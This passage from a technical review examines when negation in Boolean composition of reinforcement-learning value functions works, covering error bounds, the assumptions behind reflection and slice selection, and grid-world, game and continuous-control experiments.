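| $\lVert Q^* - Q^{\pi}\rVert_\infty$ | The largest loss, over all states and actions, from following the composed policy π instead of the optimal one |
| γ | The discount factor |
| $\mathbb{1}_{T \neq T_F}$ | 0 if the expression picks out exactly the desired goals, otherwise 1 |
| $\mathbb{1}_{R \notin \{R_g\}}$ | 0 if the task's rewards *R* match the extended rewards $R_g$ for some goal *g*, otherwise 1 |
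| $R_\Delta$ | The gap between the highest and lowest rewards |
| ε | The largest error in the learned extended values |

The second indicator is 0 only when the task has a single desired goal. The slice for that goal is then the ordinary value function, provided the wrong-goal penalty equals the ordinary low reward, as the proof assumes.

"Not *g*₃" has two desired goals, so the second indicator is 1 even if the expression is correct and the values are exact. With a discount factor of 0.95 and goal rewards of 0 or 1, the bound is then 40. If moves give no reward, all returns lie between 0 and 1, so no policy can lose more than 1 and the bound is uninformative for this task. It is uninformative whenever either indicator is 1, because returns from rewards in a range of width $R_\Delta$ can differ by at most $R_\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, half the bound.

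For random dynamics, the useful part of the theorem covers expressions that leave exactly one desired goal, where the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ). "Not A" qualifies if there are only two goals. Nangue Tasse compares this result with an earlier bound for agents that choose between old policies, which is small only if the new task is identical to an old one. His bound is small only if the expression is correct and the task has a single desired goal, a condition that excludes most negations. He describes his bound as stronger, but an old task with two desired goals meets only the earlier condition.

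With deterministic dynamics, the thesis proves a much stronger result for the composed value function $Q_F$:

$$\|Q^* - Q_F\|_\infty \;\le\; \mathbb{1}_{T \neq T_F}\,R_\Delta + \varepsilon$$

The expression no longer contains the indicator for a single desired goal or the factor 2/(1 − γ). If the expression is correct, the error in the composed values is at most the error in the learned ones.

The thesis introduces these chapters by stating that zero-shot composition holds with potentially stochastic dynamics. Its proofs support this for slices, but they give only the first bound for the resulting policy, which a counterexample in the thesis shows can be suboptimal.

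### A wrong-goal penalty that is too weak

With two-valued rewards, the penalty only has to be at most the lowest ordinary reward, because each slice equals the universal or the empty slice even if the agent stops at the wrong goal. With graded rewards, the penalty must also be low enough to make the agent go to its intended goal.

Suppose the intended goal is 30 moves away, a wrong goal is 1 move away, and the penalty is only −1. Task *M* gives a graded reward of 0.95 at the intended goal, halfway between the bounds of 2 and −0.1, so its negation also gives 0.95 there.

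| Task | Go to the intended goal | Stop at the wrong goal | Value of the slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.0 |
| Empty | −3.1 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| *M* | −2.05 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| Not *M* | −2.05 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

Reflection gives −1.0 − 1.1 + 1.1 = −1.0, but the true value is −1.1. The penalties along the route no longer cancel because the agent walks to the intended goal in the universal task but stops at the wrong goal in the other tasks.

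This error is small and may not affect behaviour, since the agent can earn more by intending to reach the nearer goal. In other cases the agent may never finish. Put two goals at the ends of a corridor 22 moves long, and let *M* give 2 at the near goal and 0.8 at the far one. "Not *M*" gives −0.1 at the near goal and 1.1 at the far one. An agent one move from the near goal should stop there for a return of −0.2, because walking to the far goal would return −1.0. With a penalty of −1, the reflected values after the recovery step are:

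| Moves from the near goal | Step towards the near goal | Step towards the far goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.3 |

The agent moves away from the near goal when it is one move from it, and back toward it when it is three moves away. At two moves the values tie, and either choice leads to a square from which the agent returns, so it goes back and forth forever. A penalty of −2.1 would be enough to prevent this, while the general formula gives −44.1.

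Random moves can make even the recommended penalty too weak for graded rewards. Suppose a safe route to goal *g* takes 9 moves, while a risky action takes 1 move and reaches *g* 96% of the time and a wrong goal otherwise. With a diameter of 9, the 2020 formula gives a penalty of −18.9.

| Terminal reward at *g* | Safe route | Risky action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.100 | 1.064 |
| −0.1 | −1.000 | −0.952 |
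| 0.95 | 0.050 | 0.056 |

The agent takes the safe route when *g* gives a reward of 2 and the risky action when the reward is lower. For a reward of 0.95, reflection gives 1.100 − 0.952 − 0.056 = 0.092, while the true value is 0.056. The doctoral thesis uses a larger penalty, which grows as the agent's control over its moves decreases.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest the lowest finite number as a penalty. This works when moves are deterministic, but with random moves each slice includes the penalty multiplied by the chance of an accident, and that product can be so large that rounding erases every other reward.

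### Tasks that end in different places

If tasks do not share their terminal states, an agent may have no slice for a goal it needs. Suppose that in "reach A" the run ends only at A, and B and C are ordinary squares. The agent's list of goals then contains only A. "Not A" requires slices for B and C, and the agent cannot compute them from the slice for A.

The same gap appears in Four Rooms. The bottom-right room is a goal in neither "top" nor "left". If each of these tasks ended only at its own goals, an agent trained on both would never end a run there, so it could not learn the value of "not top and not left" from them.

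The lower bound also disappears if runs end only at desired goals. The empty task has no desired goals, so its runs never end and its return falls without limit. Negation by reflection is then undefined because it requires a finite lower bound.

A designer could instead train the agent on a universal task that ends at all three goals and use its slices for B and C. The values in these slices can be too low for "not A", because the universal task ends at A and "not A" does not. If A is 2 moves along the corridor to B, an agent in "not A" could walk over A and earn 1.5 at B. In the universal task, the agent could not get past A, so the slice for B would contain only the penalty.

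### Step rewards that depend on the task

If tasks share step rewards, the best route to a goal is the same in every task. Designers often break this condition by adding dense rewards, which guide the agent toward a goal and may differ between tasks.

Suppose the road to B forks, with a bridge on each branch. In *M*, crossing the left bridge carries a penalty of 1 and crossing the right one carries a penalty of 2. In "not *M*", the penalties are swapped. Both bridges carry a penalty of 1 in the universal task and 2 in the empty task.

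| Task | Left bridge | Right bridge | Best crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *M* | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Not *M* | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Reflecting the cost of the best crossing gives 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, but the true cost in "not *M*" is 1. At the fork, the agent still picks the right bridge, because reflecting each bridge's own cost gives the correct value. The error affects the choice before the fork. If another desired goal with the same reward costs 1.5 from that point, the agent goes to it and misses the better route to B. The same mechanism caused the error in the earlier example with two buttons at a goal, where the best last action changed with the task.

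If the agent reaches its intended goal in every task and the step rewards for each move vary by at most δ across tasks, the error in a slice is at most δ times the number of moves on the best route in the universal task. This is because rewards in both *M* and "not *M*" lie between those of the empty and universal tasks, so their values do too, and the reflected value lies in the same range. The terminal rewards reflect exactly, so only the step rewards along the route can cause error. In the example, δ is 1 and one move is affected, so the error of 1 is the largest possible.

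Small dense rewards thus cause small errors on short routes, but a large penalty for crossing a forbidden region can cause large errors. Leahy and colleagues had to train negated tasks separately in this case.

### Discounting with a cost for moving

Reflection can stay exact under discounting, as it does in the packing tasks, where moves give no reward. It becomes inexact if the agent can reduce its loss by postponing the end of the run.

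With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step reward of −0.1, wandering forever gives a return of −1.0. Suppose undesired goals in the original corridor world give −4. In the empty task, an agent that intends to reach A would get −3.43 by walking there from the start, so it does better to wander.

With two-valued rewards, reflection and the recovery step are still exact under deterministic dynamics. Discounting also allows an agent told "not A, not B and not C" to avoid all three by moving about forever, whereas without discounting it has to end at one of them.

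Graded rewards are less forgiving. Let *M* give −2 at A and −4 at B and C, so that "not *M*" gives 0 at A and 2 at B and C. For an agent at the start that intends to reach A, the values are:

| Task | Best behaviour | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Walk to A | 1.43 |
| Empty | Wander | −1.0 |
| *M* | Wander | −1.0 |
| Not *M* | Walk to A | −0.19 |

Reflection gives 1.43 − 1.0 + 1.0 = 1.43 instead of −0.19. The best goal in "not *M*" is B, with a value of 0.77, but the agent steps towards A. On the square before A, entering the goal has a correct reflected value of −0.1, while turning back has an inflated value of 1.19, so the agent turns back. It reaches the start, sets out for A again and repeats this loop forever, with a return of −1.0.

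### Errors in learned values

An agent rarely learns exact values, even if every other assumption holds. Nangue Tasse proves that if each extended value is within ε of the truth, "or" and "and" keep the error within ε, while reflection can raise it to 3ε because it adds the errors of three learned values.

This bound also holds for longer expressions, provided the agent uses the same learned universal and empty values throughout. De Morgan's laws and double negation hold for any numbers reflected about the same midpoint, even inaccurate ones, so the result is the same as if every "not" were applied directly to a base task. Each negated base task has an error of at most 3ε, and taking maxima and minima does not increase that bound.

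The thesis also gives a bound of ε for its second form of negation, which checks whether a value is closer to the universal or the empty one and switches to the other, but this bound needs an extra condition. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the true values are 0.3 for the universal task and 0 for both the empty task and *M*. Suppose also that the agent has learned 0.2 for the universal task, −0.1 for the empty task and 0.1 for *M*. The learned value for *M* is closer to the universal one, so the agent replaces it with −0.1. The correct negated value is 0.3, so the error is 0.4.

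The bound holds if ε is less than a quarter of the gap between the two true values. In the undiscounted corridor world the gap is 2.1, so the bound holds for errors below 0.525. In a discounted task the gap can be tiny. In the earlier example, a goal 100 moves away is worth about 0.006, so the agent needs errors below about 0.0015. The goal-set method avoids this comparison because the desired goals are already known.

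### Bounds for arbitrary rewards

The lower bound of −*Q* for the sign flip is one case of a more general result by Adamczyk and colleagues. If a function *f* transforms every reward and satisfies certain conditions, the new optimal values $\tilde Q$ obey

$$f(Q) \;\le\; \tilde Q \;\le\; f(Q) + C$$

The correction *C* is the optimal value function of another task, so the agent must do more learning or planning to obtain the upper bound. For the sign flip, the reward in that other task simplifies to the discounted expected difference between the highest and lowest Q-values at the next state. The bounds are therefore close together when the agent's choices have little effect on its return.

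A further result bounds how much return the agent can lose by acting on *f*(*Q*) without training. Adamczyk and colleagues also extend their bounds to inaccurate values and use the bounds to clip estimates while the agent learns a new task.

When tasks do not share goals or step rewards, the bounds give a range for the answer and a starting point for further training. These results do not supply a replacement for reflection. In the corridor world, reflection leaves a reward of −0.1 unchanged on a move but turns the same reward into 2 at an undesired goal, so no function of the reward alone can do both.

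### Each assumption and the step it supports

Two-valued rewards make some of the assumptions unnecessary, so the table lists two-valued and graded rewards separately. Each row drops one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Step it supports | Without it, two-valued rewards | Without it, graded rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic dynamics | Recovery step; same route in every task | Slices exact, but the agent may choose a worse action | Slices can also be wrong |
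| Penalty no higher than the lowest reward | Recovery step | Recovered values can be too high | Same |
| Penalty large enough for the longest route | Agent goes to its intended goal | No harm | Wrong values; the agent may never finish |
| Shared terminal states | A slice for every goal | Missing slices; the empty task may never end | Same |
| Shared step rewards | Same route in every task | Error up to the difference between the universal and empty route costs | Same |
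| No discounting | Same route in every task | No harm | Exact if moves give 0 and no terminal reward is negative; otherwise values can be wrong |
| Terminal reward independent of the last action | Splitting a value into route cost and terminal reward | Reflected values can be too low | Same |
| Exact learned values | Every step | Error up to 3ε in reflected slices | Same |

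## Experiments in grid worlds with exact tables

In a small grid world, an agent can store one entry for each combination of state, goal and action. The table can hold the exact values, which a neural network generally cannot, but the agent still has to learn them from experience. "Not" works as the theory predicts when the tables are accurate, but reflection performs worse than looking up slices when they are noisy.

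### Sixteen tasks from two in Four Rooms

Nangue Tasse and colleagues first tested the algebra in Four Rooms. The agent moves in four directions and remains where it is if it walks into a wall. A fifth action, "stay", ends the run if the agent is on a goal. The agent learned values for "top" and "left", then composed them and acted on the result without further training.

One composed task was "neither top nor left", which requires the agent to reach the bottom-right room. That room gives the low reward in both training tasks. The table below shows how the composition works for one state, using invented distances to the four goals.

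| Room | Moves | "Top" | "Left" | "Not top" | "Not left" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-left | 4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Top-right | 9 | 1.1 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 1.1 | −1.0 |
| Bottom-left | 8 | −0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Bottom-right | 13 | −1.4 | −1.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

"And" and "or" only choose between stored numbers, so for the bottom-right room they can only return −1.4. Reflection starts with the universal task's value for that room, which is 2 − 1.3 = 0.7. It then adds the empty task's −1.4 and subtracts the −1.4 of "top", which leaves 0.7. The agent then heads for the bottom-right room, as it did in the experiment.

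Nangue Tasse and colleagues write that training on two tasks gives the agent enough information for all 16. This is true only if the agent also has the two bounding value functions. It could learn them separately, which would bring the total to four tables, or it could add the 2.1 difference between the terminal rewards to a stored value. Nangue Tasse and colleagues do not say which method they used.

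In his 2020 master's thesis, Nangue Tasse shows the value functions for all 16 tasks. He generates the value functions of the base tasks from those of the universal and empty tasks, and notes that these two are in theory enough for every two-valued task. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof credit this idea to a 2022 paper, but it was already in the thesis.

Learning extended values took more samples than learning ordinary ones. Over 100 runs, the number of samples for each grew in proportion to the number of tasks, and the two differed by a constant factor. The extra samples are worthwhile when there are many goals. In a larger test, Nangue Tasse and colleagues added goals along the walls, for 40 in total, and report that the agent needed 7 base tasks, compared with 40 for a method that has only "or". Their formula gives ⌊log₂ 40⌋ + 1 = 6, which is enough because six binary digits can label 64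 goals. They do not explain the seventh task, and the master's thesis repeats the number.

These experiments satisfy every assumption of the proof, so optimal behaviour was expected. They mainly confirm that the learning algorithm finds accurate enough values.

### Breaking the assumptions in 2020

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also tested what happens when the assumptions fail. They first replaced the constant step reward with a dense one, which rises near the desired goals:

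$$r_{\text{dense}} = r_{\text{sparse}} + \frac{0.1}{n}\left(e^{-d_1^2/4} + \dots + e^{-d_n^2/4}\right)$$

Here $r_{\text{sparse}}$ is the usual reward of 2 at a goal and −0.1 elsewhere, *n* is the number of goals, and $d_1$ to $d_n$ are the agent's distances from them. Nangue Tasse and colleagues write both parts of the reward in terms of 𝒢, which normally means the goals shared by all tasks. Here it must mean the task's desired goals, because otherwise every task would give 2 at every goal and have the same dense term.

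This violation is mild. "Top" and "left" have two desired goals each, so the extra reward is at most about 0.05 per move. If we measure distance in grid squares, the extra reward is 0.039 one square from a goal, 0.018 at two squares and 0.005 at three. A straight walk to the goal collects about 0.06 extra in total, less than the penalty for a single move. Every move still has a negative reward, so the agent cannot increase its return by walking in circles.

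The second change was to let each task end only at its own goals, so an agent could pass through another task's goal as if it were an ordinary square. The agent then does not learn the slice for the bottom-right room from either "top" or "left", and Nangue Tasse and colleagues do not explain how it obtained that slice.

They combined the two kinds of reward with shared or unshared terminal states, giving four versions of the experiment. In each, they composed all 16 tasks and averaged the returns over 100,000 episodes with random starting positions. They always scored the agent on the sparse rewards, so the test shows whether values learned from dense rewards produce good behaviour in the sparse task, not whether the composed policy is optimal for the dense rewards.

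With sparse rewards and shared terminal states, the composed policies were optimal. In the other versions, they were optimal or very close to it "for the majority of the tasks".

Nangue Tasse and colleagues then added slips, in which a move went in one of the three other directions, chosen at random, with probability 0.1 or 0.3. They kept the dense rewards and unshared terminal states, so the slip tests broke three assumptions at once. The composed policies were again optimal or very close to it. If breaking all three assumptions together did little harm, that is stronger evidence of robustness than three separate tests would give, but the cause of any loss can't be isolated. The master's thesis includes the tests of rewards and terminal states but no slip test, and lists random dynamics as future work.

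In the main paper, Nangue Tasse and colleagues conclude that all of the assumptions can be violated "with minimal impact", but the supplement limits this claim to the majority of tasks. The evidence is a set of box plots for each task, with no printed averages and no comparison between tasks that use "not" and tasks that do not. The researchers do not state how many times they repeated the training. The 100,000 episodes measure the learned policies precisely, but they do not show how much the results would vary if the agent learned its tables again.

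### More rooms and incomplete training

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof extended the environment to three maps, with 2 × 2, 3 × 3 and 4 × 4 rooms. Each room has one goal, except the middle room of the 3 × 3 map, which has none, so the maps have 4, 8 and 16 goals. They compared the original method with slice selection. The original method applies reflection, maximum and minimum to the learned tables, while slice selection copies each goal's slice from the universal or the empty table.

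The first experiments used deterministic moves and varied training from 10 to 5,000 episodes per table. Both methods reached the same optimal returns after enough training, but slice selection needed fewer episodes per table, even though the original method had more tables and so got more training in total.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suggest that the original method mixes slices while the tables are still inaccurate. In a correct table, the universal slice for a goal is at least as high as the empty one for every state and action. Before training is complete, the universal slice may be lower at some entries. A maximum then takes some numbers from each slice, and the result may match neither. Slice selection always copies a whole slice, so its numbers remain consistent with one another.

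They also ran skill machines with exact tables in an office grid world. A typical instruction was to deliver coffee to the office without breaking any decorations, which prohibits certain squares along the route. They compared slice selection from the two bounding tables, Boolean operations on the same two tables, and Boolean operations on a full set of 13. Averaged over four tasks and three runs, all three methods learned at almost the same rate, and their success rates approached 100%. This similarity is partly due to the setup, since all three reused the same universal and empty tables. Still, the experiment shows that a prohibition on the route can work in practice when the state records violations.

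### Reflection and slice selection with random slips

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested slip probabilities of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, using the same rule as in 2020. They kept the constant step reward and the shared terminal states, so these tests isolate the effect of random moves. For each slip probability, they trained the tables from scratch with a policy that chose actions at random.

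| | 4 goals | 8 goals | 16 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables for the original method | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Tables for slice selection | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Training steps per table | 200,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Tasks in the evaluation | 14 | 222 | 682 |

Each composed policy ran 200 times per task, for at most 100 moves per run, and the results were averaged over three random seeds. At low slip probabilities, both methods stayed close to the optimal return. As slips became more frequent, both fell below it, and the original method fell further.

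To find out whether "not" was responsible, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof grouped the tasks by the share of negated terms in their expressions. In "top and not left", for example, one of the two terms is negated. For each group, they subtracted the original method's return from that of slice selection. These are the differences for 16 goals:

| Negated terms | Observations | No slips | Slip 0.1 | Slip 0.3 | Slip 0.5 |
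|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 5 | 0.044 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.200 |
| 20–40% | 146 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.101 | 0.509 |
| 40–60% | 1,497 | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.106 | 0.846 |
| 60–80% | 184 | 0.030 | 0.038 | 0.226 | 1.343 |
| 80–100% | 7 | 0.035 | 0.039 | 0.301 | 2.343 |

At a slip probability of 0.5, the return lost by the original method rises steadily with the share of negated terms, from 0.200 to 2.343, but the lowest and highest groups have only 5 and 7 observations. The rise from 0.509 to 1.343 across the three middle groups is better evidence for the trend, since they contain more than 99% of the data. Without slips, the differences are small and follow no clear pattern.

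The results on the smaller maps are less consistent. With 8 goals and a slip probability of 0.5, the loss rises from −0.330 in the group with the least negation to 1.440. The original method therefore did better in that group, which has four observations. With 4 goals and the same slip probability, the losses are 0.656, 2.068, 1.807, 1.706 and 0.725, in order of increasing negation. Each of these groups has one to six tasks, which Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof say is too few to establish a trend.

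### What the observation counts reveal

The observations for 8 and 16 goals add up to 253 and 1,839, but the stated numbers of tasks are 222 and 682. The two counts match only for 4 goals, at 14 each. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof do not comment on the mismatch. The following reconstruction does not come from the literature.

They evaluated every task except the two bounding tasks on the smallest map, but only a random sample on the larger ones. If they drew a separate sample for each of the three seeds and counted each distinct task once in the table, the expected totals are about 252 and 1,833, very close to the printed ones. The mismatch therefore probably comes from how the experiment was described, not from faulty data. Separate sampling would also mean that many of the 16-goal results come from a single seed.

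The counts also suggest that each expression describes every desired room in full. This would produce the group sizes for 4 goals, which are 1, 3, 6, 3 and 1. The two rooms on the right would then be "(top and not left) or (not top and not left)", with three of four terms negated, although "not left" describes the same rooms with one term. The extreme groups for 8 goals also fit this pattern.

If this is correct, the share of negated terms measures how rarely the base tasks rewarded the rooms that the new task rewards. A task in the highest group rewards rooms that almost no base task did. The groups therefore also differ in which rooms the agent has to reach, and part of the trend could come from where those rooms are on the map. Simplifying the expressions before evaluating them would change the number of reflections and might change the loss.

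### How reflection enlarges learning errors

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof attribute the loss to estimation errors that pass from one operation to the next. They single out negation because it combines three learned values, while a maximum or minimum always returns one of its inputs.

This matches the bounds in Nangue Tasse's doctoral thesis, where an error of ε stays within ε under "or" and "and" but can grow to 3ε under reflection.

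The slice for B in the corridor world shows how this happens. Each learned value below is off by 0.1:

| | True value | Learned value |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Empty | −0.6 | −0.7 |
| "Reach A" | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| "Not A" by reflection | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| "Not A" by slice selection | 1.5 | 1.4 |

Such errors matter when they change which action looks best. At the start of the corridor world, the best first move in "not A" has a value of 1.5 and the alternatives have a value of 1.3. With slice selection, the agent is guaranteed to choose correctly if the learned values are within 0.1 of the true ones. Reflection requires them to be within about 0.033 for the same guarantee.

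The worst case requires all three errors to have unfavourable signs. If the errors are independent and have the same spread, the typical error grows by a factor of √3, or about 1.7. If the tables for the empty task and "reach A" had the same error for B, the two errors would cancel, but that is unlikely when the agent learns each table separately.

There is a stronger argument for this explanation than the one Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give. With two terminal rewards, reflection is exact for each slice even when moves are random. Exact tables would therefore give both methods the same values, and so the same behavior, at every slip probability. The gap between the methods must come from errors in the learned values. The loss that both methods share need not come from these errors, because the recovery step can fail under random dynamics even with exact tables.

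Slips make accurate learning harder. When moves are deterministic, an action always leads to the same square and its entry can settle, but slips make the target change from one visit to the next. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof used a constant learning rate of 0.1, at which an entry varies about as much as an average of 19 independent outcomes. More training removes this variation only if the learning rate also falls. They do not report a test with a falling learning rate, which would check this explanation directly.

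Operations other than reflection may also lose return. In the reconstruction above, the single 4-goal task in the lowest group contains no "not", yet the original method loses 0.656 on it at a slip probability of 0.5. One task is weak evidence, but taking minima of noisy tables can also mislead an agent.

### Accidents that the slip tests leave out

In the 2026 experiments, a run ends at a goal only if the agent chooses "stay", and Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof say this action never slips. For the 2020 tests, Nangue Tasse and colleagues describe slips only for moves in the four cardinal directions, so "stay" probably never slipped there either, although they do not say so.

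A slip can therefore push the agent onto a forbidden goal, but it cannot end the run there. The agent walks off again, with a penalty of 0.1 per move. Random dynamics are dangerous for a negated task because a run can end at a forbidden goal by accident, and neither set of experiments includes this. Testing this danger would require goals that end the run on contact, or a "stay" action that sometimes happens by accident.

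Average returns also do not show how often the agent obeyed the instruction. Ending at an undesired goal instead of a desired one after the same number of moves lowers the return by 2.1. The average loss in the most heavily negated group is larger, at 2.343, so the agent must have wasted moves in at least some runs. A run that reaches the limit of 100 moves without ending has a return of −10, so a few such runs could account for much of the loss. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof do not separate runs that ended in the wrong room from runs that never ended.

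Even an optimal agent might end at an undesired goal in these tests. The rewards are the same as in the corridor world, so avoiding an undesired goal is again worthwhile only if it takes fewer than 21 extra moves on average. At a slip probability of 0.5, the agent moves in its chosen direction half the time and in the opposite direction a sixth of the time, so away from walls it advances about a third of a square per move. If the nearest desired goal is more than about 7 squares farther away than an undesired one, the agent therefore gets a higher return by ending at the undesired one. This could easily happen on the 16-room map in a task with one desired room, so the optimal return used for comparison may include such runs.

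### Two conclusions about the same method

The 2020 tests suggest that violating the assumptions hardly matters, while the 2026 tests show large losses for negated tasks. The two sets of tests do not conflict at a slip probability of 0.1. Averaged over all observations, the original method lost about 0.016 compared with slice selection on the 16-goal map and almost nothing on the 4-goal map, and differences this small would not be visible in a box plot.

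The results at a slip probability of 0.3 are harder to reconcile. On the 4-goal map, which has the same number of rooms as the 2020 environment, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof found an average loss of about 0.7, and a loss of 2.163 in the task with the most negation. If the reconstruction of the expressions is right, this task corresponds to "neither top nor left", with one desired room that neither base task rewards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues, however, reported near-optimal behaviour at the same slip probability, with two other assumptions also broken.

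Differences in training are the most likely reason. The 2026 agent trained for 200,000 steps per table on this map, with a learning rate that kept its values fluctuating. The 2020 pseudocode continues until the values converge, though Nangue Tasse and colleagues do not give the learning rate or the length of training for these tests. If their tables were more accurate, reflection would have had little error to enlarge. The 2020 results do not include printed averages, so a moderate loss on a few negated tasks remains possible.

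The claim of "minimal impact" is therefore reasonable when the tables are accurate and a slip only delays the agent. It does not extend to noisy tables, where slice selection is the safer way to compute "not" if the agent knows the task's desired goals. But slice selection does not fix the recovery step, so it offers no extra protection when a slip can end the run at a forbidden goal.

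## Experiments with neural networks

When the agent sees the world as an image, almost every picture is a new state, so a table of values is impractical and a neural network has to estimate the values instead. Several experiments show that composed tasks can still work with these estimates, but few of them test reflection.

### Learning extended values from images

Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained a network that takes two colour images, the agent's current view and a picture of the intended goal. It outputs the estimated extended Q-value of each action for that view and goal. One network therefore represents all the slices of a task, and the goal image determines which slice it evaluates.

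The agent learns through a form of deep Q-learning. It stores its moves and, whenever a run ends, adds the final image to a collection of goals. It then trains the network on randomly drawn past moves and goals, using the same targets as the tabular algorithm. To act, it takes the action with the network's highest estimate across all the goals in its collection.

Unlike an update to a table, which changes one entry, an update to a network changes its estimates for many views and goals, so the estimates rarely converge to the exact values. Reflection then combines the errors of three networks, as it does with inaccurate tables.

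### "Exclusive or" in a game of coloured shapes

In the 2020 paper's video game, the agent moves around a two-dimensional world containing squares and circles in blue, beige and purple. It collects an object by standing on it and choosing a "pick up" action. Nangue Tasse and colleagues trained networks on two base tasks, "blue" and "square", and composed three new ones: "blue or square", "blue and square", and "exclusive or" (blue or square but not both). They report that the agent acts optimally in the new tasks, and they plot its average returns over 1,000 episodes.

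"Exclusive or" is the only one of the three that needs "not", since it means "(blue or square) and not (blue and square)". The table compares its terminal rewards with those of "neither blue nor square", which was not tested in the game.

| Objects | "Blue" | "Square" | "Exclusive or" | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | high | high | low | low |
| Blue circle | high | low | high | low |
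| Beige and purple squares | low | high | high | low |
| Beige and purple circles | low | low | low | high |

In "exclusive or", negation only has to make the blue square undesirable, because each object that the agent should collect is already rewarded by at least one base task. "Neither" is harder because reflection has to produce high values for two circles that neither base task rewards. The agent did this with tables in Four Rooms, but the game does not show whether it can do so with networks.

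Average returns also don't show which kind of mistake the agent makes. Suppose the agent is three moves from the blue square and five from a beige square, with the same rewards as in Four Rooms. In "exclusive or", the blue square is worth −0.4 and the beige one 1.5, so the networks' combined error would have to exceed 1.9 before the agent preferred the blue square, which the task forbids. A step in the wrong direction lowers the return by only 0.2, so far smaller errors can make the agent wander.

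Nangue Tasse and colleagues also ran a version with weaker assumptions. They placed the objects at random, removed the "pick up" action and ended each task only when the agent touched one of that task's desired objects. The base tasks were "purple", "blue" and "square", and the composed tasks were "purple or blue", "blue and square" and "blue exclusive-or square". They report strong performance over 1,000 episodes and expect the errors from breaking the assumptions to be much smaller than those from using a neural network.

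This version is a weak test of prohibition. If the composed tasks follow the same ending rule as the base tasks, the agent can lose time by touching the forbidden blue square in "exclusive or", but doing so does not end the run.

*World Value Functions* repeats the game with random positions and the "pick up" action, and compares the composed behaviour with optimal behaviour. The composed tasks are again "or", "and" and "exclusive or".

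### Reflection and slice selection in the same game

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof re-ran the game in 2026 to compare reflection with slice selection. In each of three runs, they trained four networks, one each for the universal task, the empty task, "blue" and "square". They evaluated the two base tasks and the three compositions from 2020. Each evaluation used 100 episodes per task, with at most 20 moves per episode.

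Both methods reached similar returns. The original method needed fewer training steps per network, the reverse of the result with tables, but it had to train twice as many. Slice selection therefore approached its final performance with less total training. The pattern was similar in all five tasks, so the reflection in "exclusive or" did not noticeably slow learning.

Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof then added random slips, with probabilities from 0 to 0.5. In the grid worlds, the original method had fallen well behind at the highest slip probabilities. In the game, the two methods had nearly identical returns throughout, and both stayed below the optimum. They suggest that the game's tasks are too simple to show the difference, since the five tasks contain only one negation in total.

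The explanation is plausible, and averaging makes a difference even harder to see. If reflection lost 0.5 in "exclusive or" and nothing elsewhere, the average over five tasks would fall by only 0.1. The result therefore does not show that networks avoid the problem found in tables. Showing that would require separate slip results for "exclusive or" and additional tasks with more negation.

### Continuous control

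Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also re-ran skill machines in the Safety Gym simulator. Skill machines combine the algebra with instructions about routes. A robot moves among buttons, cylinders and blue regions. It receives 60 numbers describing its motion and surroundings, and chooses a direction and a force. In three of the six instructions, the robot must avoid blue regions for at least part of the route.

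They compared three methods:

| Method | Learned value functions it uses | How it composes them |
|---|---|---|
| Original skill machines | Universal and empty | Boolean operations |
| Slice selection | Universal and empty | Copies slices |
| Base tasks | Universal, empty and four others | Boolean operations |

All three improved at similar rates during training, and slice selection composed tasks much faster. But the experiment used only two random seeds, and the main comparison pools instructions with and without prohibitions.

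The original skill machines also avoid the main difficulty of reflection because they build each basic task by copying universal and empty slices. Reflecting a copied slice cancels it exactly, whatever its error, and leaves the other slice. Only the base-task method reflects values from a separately trained network, and the combined results do not show how well it did on the prohibitions.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues also report experiments on a video game and a continuous-control task in their 2025 paper on task lattices. Their slides show the composed skills "top or left", "top and left" and "top exclusive-or left", so negation again appears only inside "exclusive or". On their poster, they write that the method works in continuous control and when its assumptions fail, and they mention "0.3% noise" in training and testing. Taken literally, that is about one disturbed move in 333, far fewer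 than in the grid-world tests. Neither the slides nor the poster gives a success rate for negated tasks.

### Instructions in ordinary language

*Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning* (Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2024) has the largest set of negated tasks. Its agent works in BabyAI, a simulated grid world, where it sees an image and receives an instruction such as "pick up a red object that is not a ball". Objects come in three shapes and six colours, which gives 18 kinds. Each scene contains at least one correct object and four other randomly chosen objects.

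Before the agent sees any instructions, it learns the universal and empty value functions, using a separate network for each goal. Cohen and colleagues then assemble nine base functions, one for each colour and shape, by copying slices from these two. The resulting policies succeed 98% of the time on their own tasks.

A language model translates each instruction into a Boolean expression. It knows the base functions only as "Symbol_0" to "Symbol_8", so it has to discover what they mean by trial and error:

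1. The model receives the instruction and up to ten earlier translations that worked.
2. It proposes ten expressions.
3. The agent composes a value function from each expression and tries it in 100 episodes.
4. If at least 92% succeed, the agent saves the expression as an example for later instructions. When it has two for the same instruction, it keeps the shorter one.

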